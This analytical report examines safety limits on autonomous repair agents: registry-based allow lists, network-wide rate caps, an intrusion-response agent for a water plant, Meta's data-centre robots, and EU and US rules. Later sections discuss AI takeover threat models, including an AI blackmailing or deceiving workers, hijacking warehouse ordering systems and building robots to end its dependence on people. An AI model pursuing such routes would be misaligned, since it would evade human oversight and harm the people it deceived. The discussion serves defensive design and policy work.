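The developers write an action registry, a fixed catalogue of every repair the agent is able to perform. For each one it gives the allowed values, the level of risk and whether the agent can undo it. The operator then chooses some of these actions for an allow list, and can also keep a block list, which overrides the other two:

permitted actions = (R ∩ L) − B

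If the registry (R) has 12 actions, the operator's allow list (L) contains six of them, and the block list (B) contains one of those six, the agent can use five. If the model proposes an action outside the registry, the agent discards it. Adding that action would require new code from the developers and approval from the operator.

The agent ships with repairs disabled, and an operator has to change two settings to enable them. Once repairs are enabled, the agent may by default take low-risk and medium-risk actions, such as requesting routes again, resetting a connection or switching a port off and on. Changing the figures that routers use to choose a path is high-risk and needs a person's approval.

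Some prohibitions hold even if the operator wants to lift them. The agent may not delete parts of the configuration, change routing policy, alter logins, run arbitrary commands or edit its own rules. It may not even suggest changes to those rules. This is much stricter than Malik's highest level of autonomy at Microsoft, which lets an agent refine its own procedures.

The agent must also never endanger the connections that staff use to manage the router. It recognises these partly by name, leaving alone any port whose name contains "mgmt" or starts with "lo", for loopback, an internal address that routers use to identify themselves. This rule would also protect a port called "london-2" by mistake, which does no harm, but missing a management connection would be worse. On many small networks, staff log in over the same links that carry customers' traffic, and the agent could switch off one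 of those links unless the operator had listed it.

Each repair must change exactly one target, such as one port or one connection to a neighbour. The agent may not carry out a sequence in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Smith and Pai's example is draining traffic from a port, changing the port and restoring the traffic. They argue that an agent cannot reliably handle a sequence that fails halfway. But Google's CAPA drains traffic first to keep maintenance from disrupting users. Under the draft, an agent would have to reset a busy connection with traffic still on it or leave the job to a person. A reviewed playbook that drains the traffic seems safer than either.

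### Repairs that the agent cannot undo

Automatic rollback is the draft's most useful protection against mistakes, but it works only if the agent detects the harm, and the agent rechecks only the target it changed. Switching off a faulty link may return one router's readings to normal while the diverted traffic overloads a link two routers away.

Some actions can also pass the check by changing the measurement. Smith and Pai classify clearing a port's counters as low-risk. If the alarm went off because the error counter had reached a high total, a reading of zero will look like a successful repair even though the cable is still damaged. A detector that measures errors per minute would avoid this mistake.

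The draft's rules may also conflict when a repair goes badly wrong. Smith and Pai define a remediation action as any change the agent makes in response to a fault, which seems to include a rollback. The agent must not take such actions if it has lost contact with the language model or with every human operator. So if a bad repair cuts the router off, one rule requires the agent to undo the repair and another forbids it. Exempting rollbacks from the second rule would resolve the conflict.

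A better approach is to have the router undo the change itself. Many routers have a feature called confirmed commit, which applies a new configuration provisionally and restores the old one unless a confirmation arrives within a set time, usually ten minutes. The router would then recover even if the agent had crashed. Confirmed commit works only for configuration changes. Resetting a connection, for example, can't be undone, because customers have already lost a minute of service.

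### 5,000 permitted changes an hour

Smith and Pai are unusually specific about rates.

| Limit for each agent | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs an hour, on all targets | 5 | 20 |
| Repairs a day on one target | 3 | 5 |
| Irreversible repairs a day on one target | 1 | 2 |
| Retries for one fault before calling a person | 3 | 5 |
| Questions to the language model an hour | 20 | 60 |

The agent counts its past repairs from a permanent log, so restarting it does not give it a new allowance. The maximums are strong recommendations, not absolute bans.

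The first limit, which the draft calls "global", covers only the targets of one agent, and nothing in the draft caps changes across the whole network. If each of 1,000 routers has its own agent, the agents can make 5,000 changes an hour within the rules, or 20,000 at the maximum setting. The daily limit hardly helps, because it applies to each target rather than each router. It would allow 144 port changes a day on a router with 48 ports, more than the 120 that the hourly limit allows over the same period. An operator may run the agents from a central place, but the draft still seems to be written for one device per agent.

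A shared cause could easily make 1,000 agents act together, though they would rarely do so by chance. For example, a software upgrade might change a harmless reading on every router, causing all the agents to raise an alarm at once. They would probably all consult the same language model, which might return the same bad advice to each of them. If the advice were to restart the main link, 1,000 agents could each restart one link within minutes, and each would still have four repairs left for that hour.

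One rule in the draft might slow such an event. An agent has to stop making repairs when it detects two or more critical routing faults at the same time, since the network may be recovering by itself. Agents that acted late would therefore often detect the disruption and hold back, but the rule would not stop agents that acted in the first minute, before there was any disruption to detect.

A cap for the whole network could be far lower than the 5,000 repairs an hour that the draft permits. If each router needs one repair a month, 1,000 routers need about 1.4 an hour on average. A shared cap of 20 an hour would still allow for days with many more faults than usual. Dividing the 20 equally would not work, because each agent could then make only one repair every 50 hours, and a router whose first repair failed would wait two days for another. The agents need a common counter that grants permission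 for each repair, as Google's CAPA does for its network.

The counter needs a rule for when an agent cannot reach it. Even a fallback allowance of one repair per router would permit 1,000 changes if the counter failed, so the fallback should probably cover only the mildest actions. In the talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Malhotra (2026), an engineer at Anthropic, recommends budgets that account for how reversible actions are as well as how many there are. For example, asking for routes again might use one point and restarting a main link 20.

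Stopping the agents raises the same difficulty as counting their repairs. Smith and Pai require an emergency stop for each agent. An operator who took five seconds to stop each one would need 83 minutes to stop 1,000.

### Other proposals, and an objection to fixed lists

Engineers from Huawei, Cisco, China Mobile and Telefónica have described the network-wide problem more directly. Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2026) warn in *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* that agents can each follow their own plan correctly and together put the network in a catastrophic state. Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026) add in *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* that agents with overlapping responsibilities can make inconsistent decisions about the same equipment. For example, one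 agent might move traffic onto a link that another is about to restart.

*Architecture and Requirements for Observability, Control and Intervention of Network Management Agents* (Ma, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026) would require systems to support coordination rules that cover many agents, and a way to stop an agent from outside even if it no longer responds. It does not specify how many changes an hour the rules should allow. The proposal and the two warnings are individual drafts, so the IETF has not yet agreed on an answer.

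*Architecture and Requirements for Autonomous Agent Observability, Control and Intervention* (Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026), the November version of the same proposal, criticises fixed lists because they rely on engineers predicting every way an agent might fail. This is a strong objection to lists of forbidden actions, since an agent can do something harmful that nobody thought to forbid. It is much weaker against lists of permitted actions, which exclude a new action without anyone having to predict it. However, engineers still have to predict how the permitted actions will combine, on which targets and at what moment, and the objection holds for those predictions.

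### Six packet counts and two water tanks

Le and Stadler built a software replica of a small industrial network for *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026). Three supervisory computers, two for operators and one for engineers, control two PLCs, and each PLC runs a simulated water tank. An intruder starts in the attached office network and has to find a supervisory computer, scan it, break in and learn how it controls the PLCs before being able to tamper with a tank.

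The defending agent cannot see any of these steps. Every 30 seconds it receives six counts of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. One count covers the traffic between the parts of the network, three cover the traffic between each supervisory computer and the office network, and two cover the traffic between each PLC and the supervisory computers.

The agent then takes one of seven actions: wait, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset all of them together. A reset restarts the machine and changes its password and network address. This shuts the intruder out, but it can also interrupt the plant.

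To learn what an attack looks like in the counts, Le and Stadler recorded 40,000 periods of 30 seconds, or 14 days of traffic. They calculated that a full model, covering every combination of the system's state and the agent's action, would need roughly 100 million periods, which would take nearly a century to record. They assumed instead that the counts depend only on what the intruder is doing at that moment. This makes the problem manageable but ignores other influences on the counts, such as the extra traffic that machines probably produce when they reconnect after a reset.

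The most successful agent keeps 500 complete guesses about the intruder's progress. One guess might be that the intruder has broken into the engineers' computer, has only scanned the other two, and has not touched the tanks. After every period, the agent moves each guess forward one step and gives more weight to those that fit the new packet counts. If the intruder is then inside the engineers' computer in 350 of the 500 guesses, the agent puts the probability of that at 70%.

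### What the agent learned to avoid

The agent learned by trial and error in a fast simulation, where it tried to keep its total cost low. Le and Stadler set the costs themselves:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| One corrupted tank, for each 30 seconds | 10 |
| An intruder who has broken into a computer, for each 30 seconds | 1.5 |
| An intruder who has also learned to control the PLCs from it, for each 30 seconds | 3.5 |
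| Resetting one computer | 2 |
| Resetting one tank process | 3 |
| Resetting everything | 12 |

These numbers largely determine how readily the agent interrupts the plant. A tank reset carries the same penalty as nine seconds of corruption, and a full reset the same penalty as 36 seconds. That may be reasonable for a tank that restarts at once. If a real process needed an hour to settle after a reset, an agent trained with these penalties would reset it far too often.

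Le and Stadler compared their agent with a simple rule that resets a machine when its expected penalty passes a threshold. A corrupted tank carries a penalty of 10 and a reset carries a penalty of 3, so if the threshold equals the reset penalty, the rule resets a tank once corruption is more than 30% likely. When the likelihood is just above 30%, nearly seven in ten resets would interrupt a healthy tank.

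The agent with 500 estimates had lower costs than this rule in simulation. In the replica, it did better than two agents that worked directly from the latest packet counts, and it came close to an agent that could see everything the intruder did. Giving a simpler agent the last four sets of counts instead of one did not improve it. Le and Stadler publish these results as graphs without the underlying figures, and the training graphs use a logarithmic scale, on which a gap of 0.2 means a cost about 22% higher. This makes it hard to tell how large the difference was between the agent with 500 estimates and the one that could see everything.

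Still, the experiment shows that six simple counts can reveal a lot about an attack. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) suggests showing operators the estimated probability that somebody has broken into each computer, without the automatic resets. That would give them most of the information and leave the agent with no authority over the plant.

### An agent that already knows its attacker

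When the agent moves its 500 guesses forward, it uses a model of what the intruder will do next. Pogorelec points out that the best agent therefore works from a description of its opponent. Each intruder either went for the tanks as quickly as possible, explored the network first, or avoided machines the agent had recently reset. Le and Stadler used the same three strategies for training and testing, and they acknowledge that they did not study how the agent handles other kinds of attack.

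A real intruder might break into the engineers' computer and then wait a month. An agent that expected the next step within minutes might reset healthy machines in the meantime, or be wrong about the state of the network when the intruder acted. A fairer test would be to train the agent on two of the strategies and measure its performance against the third.

The replica was also easy to break into because it had weak passwords and a flaw that has been public since 2017. An intruder who stole a valid password would not need to guess thousands of them, and would probably be much harder to detect from the packet counts.

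### Needless resets and provoked ones

Every test of the agents included an intruder, but a real plant may go for years without one. An agent that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. If, with no intruder present, it resets something needlessly once in every 1,000 decisions, it will interrupt the plant about three times a day. Le and Stadler do not report how the agent behaves when there is no attack, which a plant manager would want to know first.

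An intruder could also cause resets on purpose by sending traffic that looks like a scan, which is easy to do from the office network and requires no break-in. If the intruder provokes a full reset every ten minutes and each one interrupts the plant for two minutes, the plant loses 288 minutes a day, or 20% of its operating time. The agent causes all of this downtime with an action on its list, so the intruder never has to touch a PLC.

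Le and Stadler set no limit on how often the agent may reset a machine. The Arrcus default of three repairs a day on each target would reduce the loss to six minutes. But the intruder could then use up the three resets with false alarms and attack when the agent had none left. The limit is still worth having, as long as a person finds out at once that the agent has reached it. Smith and Pai require a call to an operator when the agent reaches the hourly limit with faults unresolved, but only recommend a notification when the daily limit blocks a repair.

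Their draft was written for routers and language models and would not formally apply to the KTH agent, but if it did, the agent would not be allowed to work as it does.

| | Arrcus draft | KTH agent |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single action | One target | Three computers and two tank processes |
| Limit on repetition | 5 an hour, 3 a day on each target | None |
| Changing passwords | Forbidden | Part of every reset |
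| If a repair makes things worse | Automatic rollback | No rollback |
| If nobody can be reached | Monitoring only | No special rule |

The full reset breaks the single-target rule most clearly, but for a good reason. If the agent reset the five machines one at a time, 30 seconds apart, an intruder could move back from a machine not yet reset to one the agent had just cleaned. Resetting all five together prevents this. The smallest possible action is therefore not the safest here, and a plant could reasonably keep the full reset on its list but require a person to approve it.

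The agent also resets tanks without knowing their water levels, which packet counts do not show. Restarting a controller is safe only when the tank is in a recoverable state. Le and Stadler leave such safety limits and a test on real industrial equipment to future work.

### When waiting is dangerous

Smith and Pai want an agent to do nothing and call a person when it is unsure whether a repair will help. They argue that a fault left alone until somebody responds usually does less harm than a wrong repair. Whether that is true depends mostly on how long the person takes to respond.

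Suppose a fault costs 1 unit a minute, the proposed repair has an 80% chance of working, and a wrong repair adds 60 units of damage. Acting is better on average when

p × c × T > (1 − p) × W

where p is the chance that the repair works, c is the cost of the fault per minute, T is the number of minutes until a person could fix it, and W is the extra damage from a wrong repair. With these numbers, the agent should act if a person would take more than 15 minutes. The last column of the table assumes that automatic rollback reduces the damage from a wrong repair to 5 units.

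| Time until a person can fix the fault | Cost of waiting | Average cost of acting | Average cost of acting, with rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 | 14 | 3 |
| 1 hour | 60 | 24 | 13 |
| 8 hours | 480 | 108 | 97 |

Waiting is the right choice in only one of these situations, when a person is ten minutes away and the agent cannot undo its mistakes. Because the draft requires rollback wherever possible, its guidance to prefer inaction is harder to justify for ordinary, reversible repairs. That guidance makes much more sense where a mistake could be severe. If a wrong repair caused a loss of 10,000 units, the agent should wait unless help was more than 41 hours away.

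The rule also depends on the language model detecting its own uncertainty. An overconfident or hostile model will not request help, so the permitted list and the rate limits have to work without relying on it.

The weakest part of the draft is its rule for an agent that cannot reach anybody. The agent must stop all repairs and only monitor, because nobody could learn of a harmful repair or step in. But a remote router may be out of contact because of a fault that the agent could fix. If the router's main link has frozen and restarting the port would bring it back, the rule leaves the site cut off until a technician arrives.

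An operator could make a narrow exception and let an isolated agent restart that one port, once a day, after ten minutes without contact. The exception has to be harmless even at the worst moment, because an intruder could cut the connection to get the agent to use it. Restarting a port that is already dead meets that test fairly well, but a full reset of a waterworks does not.

In a physical plant, doing nothing can be dangerous within minutes. If an intruder opens the inlet of a tank that will then overflow in three minutes, an operator who is ten minutes away will arrive too late, and a repair agent that acts at once may still reset the wrong machine. If the inlet had a float switch to stop the overflow, the agent could wait for the operator before resetting anything.

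## Repair robots in data centres

Software with the right permissions can restart a server, but someone has to go to the rack to replace a damaged cable. Meta is testing robots for these jobs. A robot's body can limit its authority more firmly than a list of permitted commands, since a device that can only press a button cannot pull out a cable, whatever program runs it. This limit weakens as robots become more versatile. Versatile robots might also reduce AI's dependence on people to repair the buildings it runs in, a safeguard that nobody designed.

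### Meta's trials

In August 2026, WIRED magazine described Meta's trials of repair robots, drawing on interviews with current and former workers. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarises WIRED's findings. Since June 2025, two robots from Watney Robotics, each with two arms, have been swapping network cables at Meta's campus in Altoona, Iowa. They are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Meta is also testing an arm from Kinova that turns servers off and on. At its Prometheus data centre in Ohio, machines from ABB reseat components by pulling them out and pushing them firmly back in. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* describes a scissor lift with a robotic arm that rolls around the Ohio site.

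The simplest device is a mechanical finger that presses the power button of a Mac mini or similar computer on remote command. Other robots are past the trial stage. According to Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres*, "tugger" robots move heavy racks at sites in Iowa and Virginia, and inventory robots inspect failures.

People still do much of the work, including work that the robots create. The inventory robots can struggle with corners and cables, and their greyscale cameras cannot tell a green indicator light from a red one. Staff have to move some robots from building to building and wait for their batteries to charge. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't do the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, so AI servers are among the hardest equipment for robots to maintain. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED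 that the industry had produced many demonstrations but "no provable working solution".

One Meta worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping robot could take over up to 80% of the workload in some roles. *As If There Was Any Question About Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) overstates this estimate, attributing it to the Kinova arm and applying it to the facilities' whole workload. According to tbreak, Meta has neither confirmed the figure nor set a timetable for wider use. Morale at Altoona is still low, and the worker said, "It's coming for us all, unfortunately."

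Meta's spokesperson, Francis Brennan, cited a shortage of skilled labour and said that "we need more workers, not fewer". He could be right even if robots reduce the need for technicians, because Meta's training programmes are for electricians, mechanics and plumbers, whereas the robots swap cables and restart servers. If robots took over 80% of a technician's work, Meta would need five times as much equipment to keep the same number of technicians busy.

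### From a mechanical finger to a general-purpose robot

Repair robots range from the mechanical finger to a general-purpose mobile robot, such as a humanoid, that can walk to any rack and use tools made for people. An arm bolted to the floor is somewhere in between.

| | Mechanical finger | Fixed arm | General-purpose mobile robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One button | The nearest racks | Anything it can walk or roll to |
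| Tools | A fingertip | The gripper fitted to it | Any tool it can pick up |
| Movement | None | None beyond its own length | The whole site |
| Network connection | Needs to carry one command | Carries motions and camera images | Also carries maps and new skills |
| Reprogramming changes | When and how long it presses | What it does within reach | Its entire job |

An intruder who took over a robotic finger that presses a computer's power button could only press the button at a bad moment or hold it down. The finger's physical design sets this limit, so new software can't remove it. But the limit applies to each finger separately. If one server controls 5,000 fingers, a single bad command can switch off 5,000 computers. Preventing that requires a cap on simultaneous presses that the intruder can't change.

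Once the fixed arm is on wheels, it can reach every rack on the floor, and only a map in its software keeps it away from the wrong ones. An operator can restore a physical limit by running the robot on a rail along one aisle, or by leaving a step in the doorway. At Meta, people have to move a robot between buildings, so it can damage only one building at a time. This limit is accidental, and the company presumably sees it as an inconvenience to remove.

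A battery can limit how long a robot keeps running after staff lose control of it. Suppose a robot runs for four hours on a charge and can recharge only at a dock that staff can switch off. If they cut the power to the dock, the robot will stop within four hours. A robot dexterous enough to plug itself into an ordinary socket would not have this limit.

Tools are harder to classify. Microsoft Research has built a robot that handles transceivers, small plug-in parts that connect a switch to an optical cable, and designed it to avoid touching nearby cables. A gripper made for that job would be poorly suited to turning screws. But if a robot can change its own gripper, the limit depends on which grippers are within reach and on the software that chooses among them. A motor too weak to break a connector is safe under any program, but reseating a component takes some force, so a weak motor won't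 always be strong enough. A stronger motor with a force setting is safe only as long as nobody changes the setting.

A general-purpose robot can also defeat physical locks on other equipment. Nobody could turn the key switch on the safety controllers at the Saudi plant over a network, but an intruder who controls a robot with hands could turn such a switch if the key is in the lock or within the robot's reach. The intruder could also use the robot to operate hand valves and manual circuit breakers. An operator who brings such a robot onto a site therefore needs to identify every protection that relies on an attacker not being in the room, and keep the robot away from each one.

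### Security flaws and American restrictions

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several four-legged and humanoid robots made by Unitree, a Chinese company. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. Keeping the robots off the internet would not have prevented this attack while their Bluetooth was on.

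UC Today's *US Targets Chinese Humanoid Robots Over Hacking Fears* lists what a compromised robot fleet could do in a workplace, including mapping a secure building and opening a route into the company's network. Angelo (2026) reports in *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* that large data centres already use four-legged patrol robots, which cost up to $300,000 each. Even without arms, a patrol robot is useful to an intruder because it carries a camera throughout the site.

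On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has to approve most electronic devices before anyone can sell them in the United States, stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots. It acted on a finding by national security agencies that attackers could "remotely commandeer" such robots or use them to watch Americans. Models the FCC has already approved can stay on sale, and the rule does not affect federal agencies' purchases (FCC, 2026).

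The FCC's definition follows the scale fairly closely. According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), it covers ground robots that move, operate at a distance from a person and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms). They must also have a sensor, controlling software and a data connection of at least 200 kilobits a second. Fixed industrial robots are exempt. A mechanical finger attached to a shelf and an imported arm bolted to the floor therefore fall outside the rule, but the same arm sold on a wheeled base would probably be covered.

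But the rule restricts where robots come from, not what they can do. A humanoid that counts as American-made, under the same test as for solar inverters, may have the same reach and security flaws as a banned one. The ban could also have made existing robots less safe. The FCC's ordinary procedures would have barred even security patches for robots on the list, so the FCC waived that prohibition until at least January 2029.

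Congress has considered going further. Reuters' *US lawmakers to introduce bill to ban government use of Chinese robots* (2026) describes a bill that would stop the government from buying or operating ground robots made by adversaries. NTD's *Senators Move to Ban Chinese Robots From Federal Government Use* mentions a November 2025 proposal that would also cover federal contractors. The GUARD Act, introduced in June 2026, would require security reviews of foreign humanoid and four-legged robots. The Washington Times (2026) reports that any robot not reviewed within a year would go on the FCC's list automatically. These measures all depend on the maker's country, and operators still decide what a robot may touch inside a data centre.

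### Human repair work as a check

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023) that people's control of the physical world is the best protection against a hostile AI. Services that seem fully automatic have large staffs who constantly fix things. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, he wrote, the internet would soon stop, along with any AI that ran on it. Robots could not take over the work because few had the dexterity to mend power lines or replace servers, and they too need people to repair them. Lee therefore recommended caution about introducing humanoid robots and other machines that could end AI's dependence on people.

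Depending on people for repairs gives an AI that plans ahead a reason not to destroy them, and it lets those people resist the AI by refusing to work. Unlike a rate limit or a relief valve, this check doesn't block any particular action. It is useless against an accidental fault, a human intruder, or an AI that does not care whether it survives.

The check would disappear if AI became self-sufficient. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines this as a population of AI systems that, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that sustain it, could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition depends on deployment as well as ability, so an AI clever enough to run a power station through robots would not be self-sufficient if people still ran the power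 stations and there were no robots to take over. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

Lee thinks this is much too soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation between Cotra and Lee, he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. His doubts are mostly about robots' bodies. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow is not worth having. He also points to tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the semiconductor factories if everyone in the industry vanished, even with the machines and textbooks left behind.

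Cotra suspects that poor control software is holding humanoid robots back more than poor hardware is. She expects companies to train AI on factory workers' tacit knowledge because it would be profitable, and she expects more intelligent systems to work out the rest by experiment.

Production figures don't settle the disagreement, but they help identify the assumptions it depends on. Manufacturers shipped about 15,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to PBS. If shipments doubled every year, they would reach about 15 million in 2035. If each robot lasted five years, about 30 million would then be in use, which is in the same range as Cotra's guess that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. If each robot lasted only three months, fewer than 4 million would be working at any time. A ten-year timeline based on robots is therefore just about conceivable if the doubling continues,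 the robots are durable, and one robot can do roughly one person's work. Lee's objection about durability seems to be his strongest argument, and anyone can check it as the robots spend more time at work.

### Whether a takeover needs robots

The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* separates three outcomes that people often conflate. Without robots, an AI could still kill everyone if it did not mind shutting down afterwards, or it could rule over people and have them do the repairs. It would need robots that can manage without people only if it wanted to survive in a world with no humans. Reliance on human repair workers is therefore a strong check against the third outcome but a weak one against the first two. Cotra also concedes that an AI might take over and stay in control while people still do key physical jobs, and warns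 against waiting until AI is self-sufficient before taking precautions.

The post also describes how an AI might get around the check slowly. It would gain power in one country through human allies, then spend about a year building robots, with chip factories as the hardest part. The post acknowledges that this project would be hard to hide and vulnerable to attack until it was finished. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* likewise argues that many routes to an AI takeover involve controlling new physical infrastructure. If so, its construction would give people some warning.

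However, an AI might not need the entire supply chain at the start, because it could run on existing chips for years if it had electricity, cooling and some way to repair them. At first, therefore, how long a data centre would last without people matters more than how long it would take to automate a mine.

### Many narrow machines

Even if operators accept Lee's argument and allow only narrow robots, each with a body suited to one job, these robots can together keep reducing the number of jobs left to people, without anyone deciding to replace them all. In experiments at Microsoft Research, one arm moves cables out of the way and another puts a transceiver into the port, so two machines with separate tasks complete one repair. Narrow robots have also spread well beyond cabling. RoboticsTomorrow's *Data Centers Are Expanding* (2026) describes machines that process used hardware at Amazon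 and a drilling robot that worked on ten phases of data-centre construction. Ticong (2026), in *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*, reports that 72-ton robots are helping to build solar power for another Meta site.

Lee replies that people tend to keep doing the last part of a job. A simple robot can do 90% of a task cheaply if a person sets the box of parts beside it, so companies buy the simple robot and keep the person. The remaining tasks are also scattered around the world, so a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of its work needs that person to be in Chile.

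But whether the last few per cent of repairs is enough of a check depends on what breaks when nobody does them. Suppose 2% of a data centre's servers fail every month. With no repairs, the site would lose half its servers in just under three years. If narrow robots could fix 95% of the failures, and spare parts lasted, losing half would take about 58 years. Now suppose the site also needs 20 pumps, transformers and switchboards, all working, and each fails once in ten years on average. One of them will fail about every six months, and the whole site will stop until somebody repairs it. Backup equipment would lengthen the time between shutdowns, though probably not to decades.

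On these assumptions, robots that swap cables barely weaken the check, even if they take over most of the technicians' work. The check depends on electricians and plumbers, the trades in which Meta says it needs more people. AI already adjusts the cooling in some data centres, but it can't replace a broken pump. An operator who wants to keep data centres dependent on people should worry much less about Meta's current trials than about robots that can repair power and cooling equipment, at the site and at the power stations that supply it.

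### People who help, knowingly or not

An AI without robots could pay people to act for it. In the comments on Lee's article, one reader points out that anyone can earn money from remote work and use it to hire people in cities they never visit. The reader adds that an AI could break into someone's email and blackmail them into helping it. Lee replies that a large factory needs permits and a workforce, and that workers who were building weapons would realise it and tell someone.

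How hard it would be for a hostile AI to recruit human helpers depends heavily on how many it needs. If one person in a hundred would knowingly work for it, it would have to approach about 100,000 people to recruit 1,000, and some of the others would surely report it. Recruiting 10 million would mean approaching a billion. Cotra says that once an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a few who are willing or coerced become a serious concern. Lee expects the number needed to stay far higher, probably in the millions. But he accepts that AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, if people would put up with it.

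Deception seems more dangerous than recruitment, because nobody has to be disloyal. A commenter on Understanding AI notes that workers in an Amazon warehouse pick and pack whatever the system tells them to, so an AI that controlled the system could send goods anywhere without the workers knowing. Lee's reply about suspicious workers is convincing for a weapons factory but much less so for maintenance. A technician told to replace a power supply does the same job whether the order comes from a manager or from an AI that has taken over the ordering system. Human labour is a check only if workers can find out that something is wrong and can stop together. An independent way to verify repair orders, such as a telephone call to a known supervisor, would help them find out.

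### One general-purpose robot

A single general-purpose robot could undo much of the restriction at one site. If a data centre has fifty narrow machines and one humanoid for awkward jobs, the humanoid might carry parts between the others, fit them with new tools and repair them when they break. How much the site depends on people would then depend on what the humanoid can do, however narrow the other fifty are.

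Such a robot would still wear out, and it can't easily replace its own elbow. Two could repair each other until the spare parts ran out. Neither could keep the electricity grid or a chip factory running, so although one robot matters a great deal to a single building, it adds very little to self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense. An operator could keep the robot switched off in a locked room and have two members of staff bring it out for each job.

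One of Lee's readers would ban robots with human-level dexterity, partly to protect jobs. Another would allow repair robots only under an on-site operator, who could manage up to ten of them and would not use the internet. The first reader objects that a worldwide rule has to be easy to check, and that inspectors can spot skilful hands more easily than a hidden wireless link. This is a good objection to the on-site rule as an international agreement, but it matters less within one company, where the operator can have the radios removed and control the robots by cable.

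A third commenter considers any such restriction far too expensive. The commenter would rather make AI share human goals, but admits that this may not work. The expense depends on which robots the restriction covers. Keeping general-purpose robots away from transformers and pumps would cost little today, because people already do that work, but the cost will rise as the robots improve.

Cotra would like somebody to map the whole AI supply chain and track how many people it needs each year. A data centre could start with a smaller test by keeping staff out of one hall for a month, except in emergencies, and recording every fault that the robots couldn't fix. Most rare failures of pumps and transformers wouldn't show up in a month, so staff would have to estimate those from maintenance records.

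## Government rules for AI in industrial control systems

In the earlier cases, the companies' own engineers chose most of the limits on AI. Governments have begun to set rules too, but many are only advice. The main binding law, the EU's AI Act, will not apply to AI in utilities until December 2027. Both the advice and the Act rely on people to supervise the AI, and the advice also relies on them to take over when the AI fails. However, a 2026 survey suggests that many plants could not run by hand for long.

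### Advice from nine agencies

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance that nine security agencies from seven countries, including the United States, Australia, Britain and Germany, published on 3 December 2025. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, how developers should build it securely, and what staff need to learn about it.
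2. Consider whether AI suits the task better than established technology, and manage the data, the vendors and the integration with older equipment.
3. Establish governance, which means assigning responsibilities, testing the AI away from the live plant first, and auditing it regularly.
4. Build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms.

The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because a problem can get worse before operators notice it. Where an AI changes the control logic, they suggest safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or extra points at which a person can step in. They do not ban such uses. The AI at Yokkaichi that moves two valves without anyone's approval is hard to reconcile with the advice, but an operator could argue that the AI's fixed limits are enough.

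The agencies are firmer about large language models, saying that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT) because they can invent plausible but false information. It is less clear which decisions count as safety decisions. Restarting a pump probably counts if it is the only one supplying a hospital, but does not if it fills an ornamental lake.

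The agencies prefer that the plant push readings out to the AI without giving it permanent access. This suits an AI that only gives advice. A repair agent also has to send commands, so it would need to run inside the plant's network or go through an intermediary, as in a brokered repair session on a solar inverter. The guidance contains little about such agents. Both of its worked examples are of predictive maintenance, in which AI forecasts when equipment will need work. In one, an AI warns of generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk listed is that staff might replace parts too early.

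The agencies also want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's results must be before they make that switch, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Operators should also ask vendors for a way to turn off AI features. Logs should record the AI under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of staff and other machines.

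CISA and its partners state that following the document is voluntary. A utility can still make parts of it binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract.

### "Safety components" under the EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes heavy requirements on AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, managing road traffic, or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

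The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the EU's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or better performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

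That exception matters for repair agents because the provider of an AI system determines its intended purpose. A supplier could describe an agent as a labour-saving tool and never mention safety, but under the exception that description would not by itself keep the agent out of the high-risk class if its failure could hurt somebody.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published in May before the EU had adopted the new definition, explain how the Commission would apply these ideas. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists three conditions in the draft for AI to count as high-risk. The AI must be intended as a safety component, it must help to run one of the listed services, and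 the government must have designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity". The same repair agent could therefore be subject to the high-risk duties at a big city's waterworks but not at a small town's.

The draft also takes a narrow view of safety components, requiring them to protect the infrastructure directly. Its examples include the following.

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
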